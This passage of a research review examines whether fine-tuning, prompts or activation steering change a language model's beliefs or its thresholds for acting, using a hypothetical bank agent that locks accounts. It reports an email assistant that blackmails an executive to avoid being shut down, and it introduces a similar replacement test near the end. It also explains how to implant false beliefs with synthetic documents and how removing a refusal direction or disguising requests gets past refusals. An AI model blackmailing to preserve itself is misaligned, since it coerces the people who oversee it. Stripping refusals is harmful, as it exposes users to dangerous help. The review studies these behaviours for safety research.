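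### Training on reactions to everyday events

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, separated the training material from the test more carefully. They started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

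Wu and colleagues used six core beliefs in three pairs: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short replies to questions such as "What went through your mind?" after everyday events. Wu and colleagues then took ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each model on each belief's replies.

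The researchers inferred what the copies had come to believe from an inventory of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. They didn't have the model write an answer, but took its choice to be the reply to which it gave the highest average log-probability per token. Nine clinicians who hadn't seen the key matched the replies to the intended beliefs 79.5% of the time.

The training replies were all immediate thoughts, so the main analysis used five other kinds of item, such as what the person does next or why the event happened. Before training, copies chose the belief they were about to learn 16.7% of the time on these items, which is chance. After training, they chose it 31% to 41% of the time. Copies of three models trained on neutral replies to the same events didn't show this pattern. The change was more than a shift in mood, because the trained belief made up about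 half of the replies that matched its sign, negative or positive, compared with a third by chance.

The training prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. With no system prompt, or with one that described the model as a helpful assistant, 44% to 88% of the shift remained. This is evidence that the shift was not just role-play prompted by the training prompt.

Two other results make it less clear that the training changed a belief. The copies changed their judgements about other people, including one who never appeared in training, by about as much as their judgements about themselves. And when the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after the bare prompt "Say something.", the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from more than 20 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the change was a preference for certain replies regardless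 of the situation, similar to the preference for "No" that Dong and colleagues found. This doesn't rule out a general belief about oneself, which might also apply in every situation, but a belief about a threat has to depend on the case.

### Saying "I don't know" more often

Wu and colleagues also ran 17 behavioural measures, one of which closely relates to the distinction between belief and threshold. Models trained to believe they were incapable chose "I don't know" on factual questions more often than those trained to believe they were capable. The two versions seemed to know about the same amount, since they answered almost equally many questions correctly without that option. On the questions that both got right, the version trained to believe it was incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.

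Saying "I don't know" protects a model from giving a wrong answer, much as a lock protects an account. The incapable copies may have put a lower probability on their answers being right, or they may have needed a higher probability before answering. The researchers also measured stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 9, which allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. Each figure below is the difference between copies trained on the negative belief and copies trained on its opposite.

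| Model | Confidence, worthless | Confidence, incapable | "I don't know", worthless | "I don't know", incapable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.44 | −2.33 | +2.7 points | +6.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.39 | −1.50 | +0.8 points | +15.8 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −1.41 | −0.73 | +7.4 points | +11.9 points |

Two more training runs of Llama gave the same pattern as the first. If lower confidence alone caused the abstention, the worthless copies should have abstained about as much as the incapable ones. In Gemma, the incapable copies' confidence fell less than the worthless copies' did, but their abstention rose more. So the training may have changed the threshold for answering. But Wu and colleagues didn't design this comparison to separate beliefs from thresholds, and the stated numbers may reflect a gloomy tone more than an estimate. A proper test would use the same questions in separate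 conversations, asking for a probability in one and offering "I don't know" as an answer in the other.

The researchers had predicted which pair of beliefs would most affect each behaviour, and many of the predictions failed. Apart from the one about abstention, the only prediction that clearly held in all five sets of trained models was that copies trained to believe they were worthless would state their own needs less often. Training a model to believe it was unlovable had no clear effect on its behaviour. Any negative belief changed how readily models gave up on hard problems and trusted others, but none changed how readily they agreed with a user's wrong answer. Their acceptance of an unfavourable division in a negotiation changed in the opposite direction to the prediction.

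Wu and colleagues also tried putting the belief in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. This reproduced the effect in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, counting whichever of three prompts worked best, which suggests that the content of the belief matters and that the effects aren't just damage from training. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where prompts raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by at most 2.2 points, compared with 15.8 after training. The most striking result, the 5.6-fold figure, also comes from Qwen3-8B, so fine-tuning itself may explain it, rather than the belief.

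Refusals of harmful requests stayed between 94% and 100% whatever the belief, so there was almost no room to detect an increase. The result does suggest the positive beliefs didn't make the models much more willing to help with harmful requests. None of the six beliefs concerned danger from other people, so there was little reason to expect a larger change in refusals.

### Teaching a fact with invented documents

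Threat beliefs are often about facts, such as how common account theft is. Researchers can try to change such beliefs with synthetic document fine-tuning, a method Anthropic researchers described in 2025. A language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat a false claim as true, and the researchers then continue training the target model on them. None of the documents describes how to act in the test.

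Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models hold such beliefs. For each of 24 false facts, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents and as many ordinary web pages. One of these facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. They looked for three signs of depth:

- The model uses the fact where nobody mentions it, for instance when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
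- It keeps the belief under pressure, for instance in a four-turn debate with another model or after a warning that its training included something false.
- Probes read its activations for the false fact as they read those for true statements.

Models fine-tuned on documents often passed all three tests. Models given prompts written to be as convincing as possible did well on the first test but tended to abandon the claim when challenged. A bank that states the rate of theft in a prompt may therefore get an agent that acts on that rate without believing it.

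Implanted beliefs held up much better when they were plausible. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to pick out implanted falsehoods. These failed only on the most plausible ones, missing all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of five about earlier events. A claim that thieves now control 7.5% of a bank's flagged accounts is plausible, so it should be fairly easy to implant.

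In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid a new training run for every fact. They trained a single Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put new facts in the same part of the prompt and counted an answer as a success if it relied on the new fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

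Since a model could learn to go along with the fact and stop mentioning the prompt, the researchers also translated its activations into the words they favoured and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. Just after a false fact, the original model averaged 0.53 such words and the trained one 0.01. But training also cut the count for false statements outside the marked part of the prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3. So some of the apparent belief may be a weaker tendency to notice falsehood in general.

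Ordinary document training has a similar side effect. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. Models trained on documents about one false fact gave these things a 34% chance of being real on average, up from 1% in the original model. If the bank used such documents to teach its agent that theft is common, the agent might also become more likely to believe a thief's story about a lost phone.

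It is much less clear whether an implanted belief changes a drastic action. Sutradhar and Roger tried a scenario in which an email assistant learns that an executive will shut it down and finds evidence of his affair in the same inbox. The assistant blackmailed him in 8 of 120 runs when the marked part of the prompt included a fact stating that the mailbox was a live corporate account, compared with 13 of 120 without it. They don't claim that the model believed this fact, since behaviour alone can't distinguish believing from going along. The training made a far bigger difference. The original 27-billion-parameter model blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs and the trained one in 33 of 240, although nobody had trained it on blackmail. Someone comparing only these two rates might have attributed the drop to a belief about the situation.

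### Teaching a willingness to take risks

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained the other side of the decision. They gave models pairs of investments with stated returns and risks, and described the choices by

V = μ − βR

where μ is an investment's expected return, R measures its risk and β is how strongly the model dislikes risk. They picked a target β, calculated how far each choice should favour one option, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match those odds. On new pairs of investments, a target of 0.0001 produced an estimated β of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456.

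The standard errors Buchanan and Foster report put both targets outside the 95% confidence intervals, although they say the targets fall within them. The estimates miss by about 4 and 3.5 standard errors. These misses are small in practical terms, and the training did install roughly the intended attitude to risk.

The training also made the models' choices much more consistent. The same difference in value moved the two trained models' log-odds about 26 and 18 times as far as it moved the original's. In a threat test, a similar change would make the curve steeper as well as shift it. The experiment leaves out belief by design, since every prompt states the risks. Nobody checked whether the trained models had become more optimistic about investments whose risks were not stated.

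The bank could adapt the method to locks. Each practice case would state a probability of theft, p, and the training would aim for

log-odds of locking = κ[logit(p) − logit(0.2)]

With κ at 2, the agent should lock 16% of accounts when p is 10%, half when p is 20% and 94% when p is 50%. Because the prompt supplies the probability, the agent has less reason to change its own estimates. The bank would still need to check that the new threshold applies to ordinary logs, which don't give a probability, since the agent might learn only how to respond to a stated probability.

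### Two copies with the same number of locks

An experiment could combine these methods to check whether behavioural tests can tell a changed belief from a changed threshold. The bank would train one copy of the model to expect more theft and another to lock accounts on weaker evidence, adjust the training until both lock the same accounts, and give them to evaluators who don't know which is which.

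An evaluator must not be able to tell the trained copies apart by the topic of their training material. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that researchers can read traces of narrow finetuning by comparing a model's activations with the original's. If only one copy had read documents about theft, an evaluator could identify that copy from the topic and learn nothing about belief. So every copy should get the material on threat beliefs and the material on action thresholds, in the same amounts and with the same range of stated probabilities. Only the numbers that set the belief or the threshold should differ.

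| Copy | Rate of theft in the documents | Practice cases lock from |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2% | 50% |
| Higher belief | 7.5% | 50% |
| Lower threshold | 2% | 20% |
| Both changes | 7.5% | 20% |

In principle, the higher-belief and lower-threshold copies lock identical accounts, but in practice they won't learn the intended numbers exactly. The bank would have to tune the training until the copies' lock rates agree at every strength of evidence. If they matched only in the total number of accounts locked, an evaluator could tell them apart by which accounts they lock.

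Before handing the copies over, the bank should verify the belief with questions that the evaluators won't use. Following Slocum and colleagues, it could ask the copies to estimate a bank's annual fraud losses or suggest a price for theft insurance. Without this check, the evaluators might reach a wrong verdict only because the training had failed.

Evaluators could then ask for probabilities and offer locks in separate conversations. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) fits curves of this kind, relating a model's perceived risk to how cautiously it acts, and separates a curve's position from its steepness. If the comparison copy rates an account at 20%, both altered copies should lock it half the time, but the higher-belief copy should report 50% and the lower-threshold copy 20%. The higher-belief copy should also send more warnings, unless training on locks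 has lowered the threshold for every action.

In the bank's crossed design, stating the true rate of theft should make the higher-belief copy behave normally again, but beliefs implanted by documents tend to survive direct challenge. The copy may ignore the stated 2%, and an evaluator would then mistake its changed belief for a changed threshold. The prompt should therefore give a rate for this particular set of accounts, which the copy could accept without giving up its belief about banks in general.

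Testing a single pair of copies would give weak evidence, because an evaluator who guesses is right half the time. With ten pairs, each trained from different random seeds, a guesser gets at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Some evaluators should see only the choices, some should also see the reported probabilities, and some should see both of these and the activations, so that the bank can measure how much each kind of access helps. The bank could also include a copy that treats an ignored theft as four times as damaging. If evaluators who see only choices, with no rates or costs in the prompts, can tell that copy from the higher-belief one, the training has probably left some unintended clue.

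Parts of this experiment already exist. Slocum and colleagues show how to implant the belief and test it, and Buchanan and Foster show how to train an attitude to risk. Dong and colleagues deliberately shifted a criterion through distillation, though mostly by teaching a preference for "Yes". Sutradhar and Roger note that researchers have also used document-trained models to test auditing methods. None of the training studies described above tests whether evaluators can tell a higher-belief copy from a lower-threshold copy that acts equally often.

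## Harm judgement and refusal inside chat models

Evaluators who can read a model's activations could look for separate signals of belief and action. Researchers have come closest to this with refusals. A chat model that refuses a request may have judged it either harmful or harmless. Here, the harm judgement corresponds to the threat belief, and the refusal corresponds to the protective action.

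### One direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, describe the method. Researchers subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at a position after the end of the request. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a vector v. If h is an activation, its reading on v is v · h, and removing v means replacing h with

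h − (v · h)v

Removing a direction v from an activation deletes only the part that points along v. In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, removing the refusal direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

The direction could represent the judgement that a request is harmful, which then leads to refusal, or the refusal itself. The method can't separate these two possibilities, because chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so the two averages differ in both judged harmfulness and refusal.

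### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate harm judgement from refusal in three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). Software wraps each request in a template, which ends with tokens that mark the start of the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template. At both positions, the model has already processed the whole request.

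The models refused harmful requests less often without the closing markers, so the researchers suspected that the markers matter. Llama 3 refused 96% of harmful requests with the markers and 59% without them. The rate fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2.

The analysis relies on the models' mistakes, because harm and refusal come apart there. A model sometimes accepts a harmful request, and sometimes refuses a harmless one, as when Llama 3 declined to suggest an easy way to leave a job because the user had written "sever my employment". At each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, giving μ₁, and for harmless requests that it accepted, giving μ₀. For each mistake, with activation h, they calculated

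s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive s means the mistake looks more like a refused harmful request than an accepted harmless one.

| Position | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | Look like other harmful requests | Look like other harmless requests |
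| End of the template | Look like other accepted requests | Look like other refused requests |

Activations group mainly by harm at the last token of the request and mainly by refusal at the last token of the template, though in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appears only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the positions between these two tokens and just before the last token of the request. The last token of the request was the only position where both refused harmless requests and accepted harmful ones grouped by harm in all three models.

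The accepted harmful requests are weaker evidence than the refused harmless ones. With the full template, the models refuse almost everything in two standard collections of harmful requests, so the researchers used a third, broader collection to find enough requests that the models accepted. If those requests are also milder, they would look more like harmless ones whatever the position encodes. The reading at the end of a request may also depend heavily on which token comes last. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), this explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs.

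### Asking whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues then made a steering vector from each position. The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the average activation for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, measured at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averages about 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles.

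Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Someone who saw only Llama 3's refusals could hardly tell which direction the researchers had added.

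The reply-inversion test makes the two vectors predict different answers. Suppose a user wants to know how to kill the lights in a room. The researchers put the request in a prompt that ends by asking whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that comes to see the request as harmful should now answer "Certainly", although the same change would make it refuse the plain request. A model that has only become readier to refuse should keep answering "No". These are the main results for Qwen2:

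| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | Tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The other two models behaved similarly, though Llama 3 needed a different wording of the question because small models sometimes answered the original request instead.

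The harmfulness direction results are good evidence of a changed judgement. The same vector makes the model refuse a request but answer "Certainly" to a question about that request. A preference for refusing words would have produced "No" in both cases. Dong and colleagues' reversed questions about tools work the same way.

The results for the refusal direction are much less informative. An unsteered model already answers "No" when asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, so a steered model would also answer "No" if the vector did nothing or merely favoured that word. In the third row of the table, steering away from refusal makes the model more likely to answer that a harmless request could cause harm. This is probably because the steering also moves the model away from the word "No", since it would make little sense for a model to see more harm in a harmless request when it is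 less inclined to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the closing markers. When they added the refusal direction only to the tokens before the question, Qwen2's answers barely changed. This comparison is fairer because both directions are added to the same tokens, and it still favours their conclusion. But they didn't compare either direction with random vectors, so some of the changed answers may have come from disturbing the network.

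A further test on Qwen2 shows that the model represents different kinds of harmfulness differently. The researchers took requests involving hate, harassment or violence and steered the model away from harmfulness, using directions made from different categories of harmful request. At the best layer, a direction from the same category made the model answer "No" to 100% of the requests, as did one from adult content. A direction from political campaigning reached only 32%, and the average over all categories reached 52%. The refusal directions from different categories were much more alike. A tester who wants to read a belief about account theft should therefore make the direction from cases of theft rather than from harmful requests in general.

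### What later experiments found

Chua and colleagues found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, though the degree of separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 might conclude that the model has a single signal for harmfulness and refusal.

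The steering result has replicated less well. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the reply-inversion test on newer models. Steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B. It seemed to reverse 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter run on Llama, with vectors of equal length and a random direction for comparison, it reversed none and pushed the answers towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore relies on the Qwen result alone to claim that the direction affects judgement.

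Adding a harm signal may also have no lasting effect within the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which the signal separating harmful from harmless requests is weak and peaks in the middle layers. The changes that accompany refusal are large, occur in later layers and are almost at right angles to this signal. When the researchers added the harm signal at layer 10, its effect on refusal words died out before the output.

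Reblitz-Richardson also removed the refusal direction and tested whether moral judgement changed. In OLMo-3-7B, refusals fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral questions hardly changed (73% against 75%). In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. By Sternberg's standard, refusal looks separately modifiable from moral judgement in OLMo but not in Llama, at least by this method.

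Some refusals may involve no judgement of the request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that they could make a model refuse an innocent prompt by adding a single word the model associates with harm, whether or not the word affected the prompt's meaning. If the bank's agent worked like this, a harmless mention of "fraud" in a customer's message could lead it to lock the account.

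Most of these models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the three that Zhao and colleagues used date from 2023 and 2024. They call their paper an existence proof and say that larger models may represent harm and refusal differently. A model that reasons before it answers can also change its assessment partway through, and a reading taken at the end of the prompt would miss that change.

### When a model fails to refuse

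Zhao and colleagues' readings can show whether a wrong decision came from a wrong judgement. The researchers classified each request as harmful if its harmfulness score, averaged over the layers, was above zero. For each kind of mistake, the table gives the share of cases where this classification was still correct.

| Model | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmless requests the model refused |
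|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 94% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 59% | 79% |
| Qwen2 | 55% | 92% |

In most of the needless refusals, the reading of the model's internal state still classed the request as harmless, so an inflated belief in harm explains them poorly. When Llama 2 accepted harmful requests, it also seems to have judged them correctly but not acted on that judgement. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, though, the reading missed more than 40% of the harmful requests that the models accepted. Those models may not have recognised the harm, or they may have recognised it without the reading detecting this.

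The reading can fail. On a separate set of hateful texts, Qwen2's reading flagged 40%. After the researchers added a few examples of the same kind to the average for harmful requests, it flagged 92%, even though the model hadn't changed. If the bank used a reading built from last year's frauds, it might wrongly conclude that its agent saw no danger in a new fraud.

Some kinds of disguised request, written to get around refusals, lowered the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high. Others seemed to lower both. Chua and colleagues found the same mix of results in newer models, and in some cases both signals returned once the model had begun to write a harmful answer.

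Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful requests, using between 50 and 400 examples. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores for these requests stayed almost the same. This fits a higher threshold for refusing better than a weaker belief in harm. But part of the refusal signal also survived the training. The researchers computed the vector between harmful requests that the model now accepted and harmless ones, and adding this vector still made the model refuse. The training may therefore have acted on a later step, between the refusal signal and the words of the answer.

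### Where the threshold would be

Even if the harmfulness direction measures belief, the refusal direction doesn't measure the threshold, which is the level of the harm signal at which refusal begins. The refusal signal rises when the model is about to refuse, whether the reason is a strong belief in harm or a low threshold.

Suppose a model refuses half the time when its harm reading is 6. One update only raises every reading by 2, while another only lowers this threshold to 4. Both updates add the same refusals and raise the refusal signal. Comparing the harm readings before and after each update distinguishes them, provided that a reading means the same thing both times.

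Training can break that condition. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a set of moral directions in OLMo-3 and found that one stage of training rotated them by about 40 degrees. If a signal turned by 40 degrees without weakening, its reading on the old direction would fall by about a quarter, and a tester would mistake this for a weaker belief. The bank should therefore fit a new direction for each version of its agent and convert the old and new readings to a common scale, such as how often accounts with that reading are really stolen. Even then, the two scales will match only if the update didn't change how well the agent recognises theft.

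In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 88% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, such as English and German, but only 44% in languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. Aziz and colleagues call a failure to recognise harm and a failure to act on it "observationally indistinguishable", so they examined the models' internal representations. A direction they derived from the well-resourced languages still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time in most of the languages. They conclude that the models represent the harm but often fail to act on it.

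Aziz and colleagues also found lower scores for harmful requests in the languages with little text, where they had to add more of the direction to get the most refusals. If the score measures belief in harm, these results fit a weaker belief with an unchanged threshold, rather than a failure to act. But Aziz and colleagues took the score at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues find mainly information about refusal. If the score mainly reflects refusal, a low score means only that the model was less close to refusing, which its answers already showed.

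### What a causal test needs

Before the bank interprets a vector as a belief or a threshold, it has to show that the vector has a specific effect on the agent, which a few checks can establish.

The effect should grow as the bank adds more of the vector and reverse when the bank subtracts it. Zhang and colleagues found this for refusal in eight models. Adding the vector should also change behaviour in the expected way, which isn't guaranteed. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction can separate two kinds of case very well and still produce the opposite behaviour when added.

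Random vectors of the same length should do much less. The comparison needs several of them, because a single random vector can have effects of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of story-writing, one random direction moved the measured outcome by about 7 to 8 percentage points at the higher strengths. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), a steered model pressed a button again more often when the button had failed to end the steering. The gap was 58 points with a vector for pain and 52 with a random one, so it is weak evidence of an effect specific to pain. Zhang and colleagues also compared their direction with others that disturbed the model's output to the same degree, which is a stricter test than matching length.

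Readings also need to be compared with readings along random directions. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted prewritten reasoning into the replies of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, the model's refusal reading shifted as expected, but readings along about one in five random directions shifted as far.

If the agent normally depends on the vector, removing it should also change the agent's behaviour. Adding the vector shows what the agent can do under an unusual push. The vector in *The Pain Axis* was active in 140 conversations where users insulted or dismissed the model. Steering along it made a model choose a button that did only harm, but the model never did so in 560 first choices without steering. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives better evidence of normal dependence, because removing features aligned with either of two refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B reduced refusals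 mainly in the matching category of request.

The agent should also remain competent, because one that has lost track of its task might lock more accounts for reasons unrelated to theft. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers scored 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers shaped with a prompt.

### Steering as a change in prior belief

A vector that passes all these checks may still have two interpretations. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that steering changes a model's prior belief, the probability it assigns to something before processing the evidence in the prompt.

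They tested this mainly with five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. The prompt first gave up to 128 examples answered in character, and the researchers also steered the model towards or away from the persona. "Yes" was the in-character answer to half the statements and "No" to the other half, so a preference for either word couldn't produce the result. They describe the model's answers by

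log-odds of an in-character answer = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the amount of steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's starting inclination. The constants a and γ set how strongly steering and examples count, and α makes each further example count for less.

Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the log-odds are −4 + √N, so the model answers in character half the time after 16 examples. With m = 2, the log-odds are −2 + √N, so the model reaches the same rate after 4 examples, 12 fewer than without steering.

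The formula predicted Llama-3.1-8B's average answers at steering strengths that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98. However, the pattern did not hold under very strong steering. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

The close fit supports the formula but not the name of its first term. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the chance of an in-character answer equals the model's belief in the persona, which leaves no room for a threshold. The bank's agent has one. It locks an account when

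ln(prior odds of theft) + ln(strength of the evidence) + a·m ≥ ln(F/L)

Suppose steering contributes a·m = 1.39, or ln 4. We can add this to the first term, which quadruples the prior odds of theft, or move it to the other side, which lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%. The agent locks the same accounts either way, so both descriptions fit its behaviour equally well, as with the bank's two possible updates.

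The ambiguity about the bank's locks therefore also arises inside the network. The bank knows exactly which numbers it added to the activations, but not whether they represent a higher chance of theft or a lower threshold for locking. The word "belief" is especially doubtful for a persona. A model that has become more like a narcissist may have changed its beliefs, its goals or its way of talking, and Bigelow and colleagues' questions don't distinguish between these changes.

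### What breaks the ambiguity

The bank can separate the interpretations by measuring other responses as well as locks while it steers the agent. The table shows the expected effects of adding four kinds of vector. In the last column, the prompt gives a probability of theft instead of the log, and the agent should use that probability rather than its own estimate.

| What the vector represents | Reported chance of theft | Locks | Warnings | Raised limits | Locks at a stated probability |
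|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that theft is likely | Rises | Rise | Rise | Fall | Same |
| Concern about ignored theft | Same | Rise | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Readiness to lock | Same | Rise | Same | Same | Rise |
| Preference for "Yes" | Same | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |

The agent's reported chance of theft and how often it locks the account at a stated probability can distinguish a stronger belief in theft from a greater concern about it, which the three actions alone can't do. However, a vector might change how the agent talks about numbers, so the bank should also ask for the chance that the account is safe, which should fall if the agent believes more strongly in theft. This applies the logic of reply inversion to probabilities. The agent also might not accept the stated probability, a problem that occurred with some models in the experiments with stated rates.

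Zhao and colleagues' test covers part of the table, comparing one action, refusing, with one report, whether the request could cause harm. The harmfulness direction changed both, as expected if it represents a belief about harm. The refusal direction changed refusals but apparently not the judgement of harm, as expected if it represents readiness to refuse, though a bias towards answering "No" may explain that result. The test did not check whether either direction changed a second protective action, such as warning the user, and no prompt fixed the probability of harm.

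### Steering attitudes to risk

A gambling study, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, comes close to testing the other side of the table. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) sought a vector representing how much a model likes risk. They had Gemma-2-9B choose 3,000 times between two gambles, each with stated chances of winning $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, the gamble it chose was paired with a new random one, so the gambles it liked best came up most often. They then recorded the model's activations at a given layer as it considered each gamble, and found the weighted combination that best predicted its preferences. They used those weights as the steering vector for that layer.

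The vectors were tested on four new choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. Adding a vector made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. Since every prompt stated the odds, the natural explanation is that the vectors changed the model's values. A vector made from pairs of words such as "danger" and "safety" barely changed the choices, so knowing which activations go with talk of danger was little help in changing how much risk the model would take.

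But the vectors for risk preference also affected risk perception. Zhu and colleagues asked the model to rate 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam, from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky), and steering shifted the ratings. When they steered the final layer towards risk and let the model write freely, it described stealing a cable television connection as "a slightly more minor offense".

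If each vector had changed only the model's risk preference, its ratings of how risky activities are should have stayed the same. So the vectors may have failed the test of selective influence, or a single feature may underlie both choices and ratings. The ratings also measure belief imperfectly, because an activity can count as risky when harm is likely or when it would be severe. Asking for the probability of a specific injury would have measured belief more directly.

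The effect on choices was strongest at layer 39 and the effect on ratings at layer 8. Zhu and colleagues compare this with how perception comes before decision in people. If beliefs about danger and attitudes to it formed at different depths, the bank could intervene on one without the other. However, each layer had its own vector, so the two peaks may involve quite different vectors. The researchers also picked the best layers from the same results they report, and compared their vectors with two other constructed vectors but not with random ones.

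Steering doesn't always change a model's judgement or behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a Gemma model along a direction for whether a gambling loss was final or only on paper. The typical change in its bets was zero. Even strong steering barely affected the model's judgement, raising the share of cases it classified as final from 14% to 20%.

### Whether the belief signal carries the effect

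Even if a vector for theft changes every measure in the expected way, something else might cause the extra locks after an update. The bank can test this by patching, which means copying part of an activation from one run into another. It adds a sign of theft to a harmless log, then resets only the activation's reading on the theft direction to its value for the original log. Suppose the added sign raises the rate of locking from 20% to 60%, and restoring the old reading lowers it to 25%. The theft direction then accounts for 35 of the 40 points, or about 88% of the effect. If the rate instead stayed near 60%, the agent would be using the sign without relying on that direction.

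Reblitz-Richardson ran a related test on OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmful request is for help embezzling an employer's money and the harmless one is for help managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activation from one request into the other, then measured how much of the full change this produced in the refusal signal and in a signal of moral judgement.

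| What the test copied | Share of the change in refusal | Share of the change in moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One moral direction | 3% | 5% |
| Three moral directions | 27% | 46% |
| Eight moral directions | 22% | 59% |
| Sixteen moral directions | 24% | 66% |

Copying the harm direction alone transferred 33% of the change in refusal. Copying wider moral information as well transferred more of the change in judgement, but no more of the change in refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on a narrow sense of harm, and that about three-quarters of what drives them lies outside the moral directions. The evidence is thin because an interval for the gap between refusal and judgement includes zero. The outcomes are also internal signals rather than actual refusals. In a related test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests.

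In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral directions transferred 85% of the change in refusal and 79% of the change in judgement, while the harm direction alone transferred 59% of the change in refusal. Directions of this kind can therefore account for most refusals in one model and a minority in another.

This limits what the bank can conclude from a constant reading. If the agent's theft reading stays the same after an update while its locks double, its threshold for locking may have fallen. But if the reading captures only a third of the information that drives the locks, the extra locks could come from information it leaves out, including other beliefs about the account.

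## Threatened agents, emotion representations and the belief that a test is real

The best-known test of drastic action puts the agent itself in danger, rather than a customer, a patient or a user as in the cases so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devised the test, and Sutradhar and Roger's blackmail scenario resembles it. An assistant learns from a company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The assistant can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the replacement.

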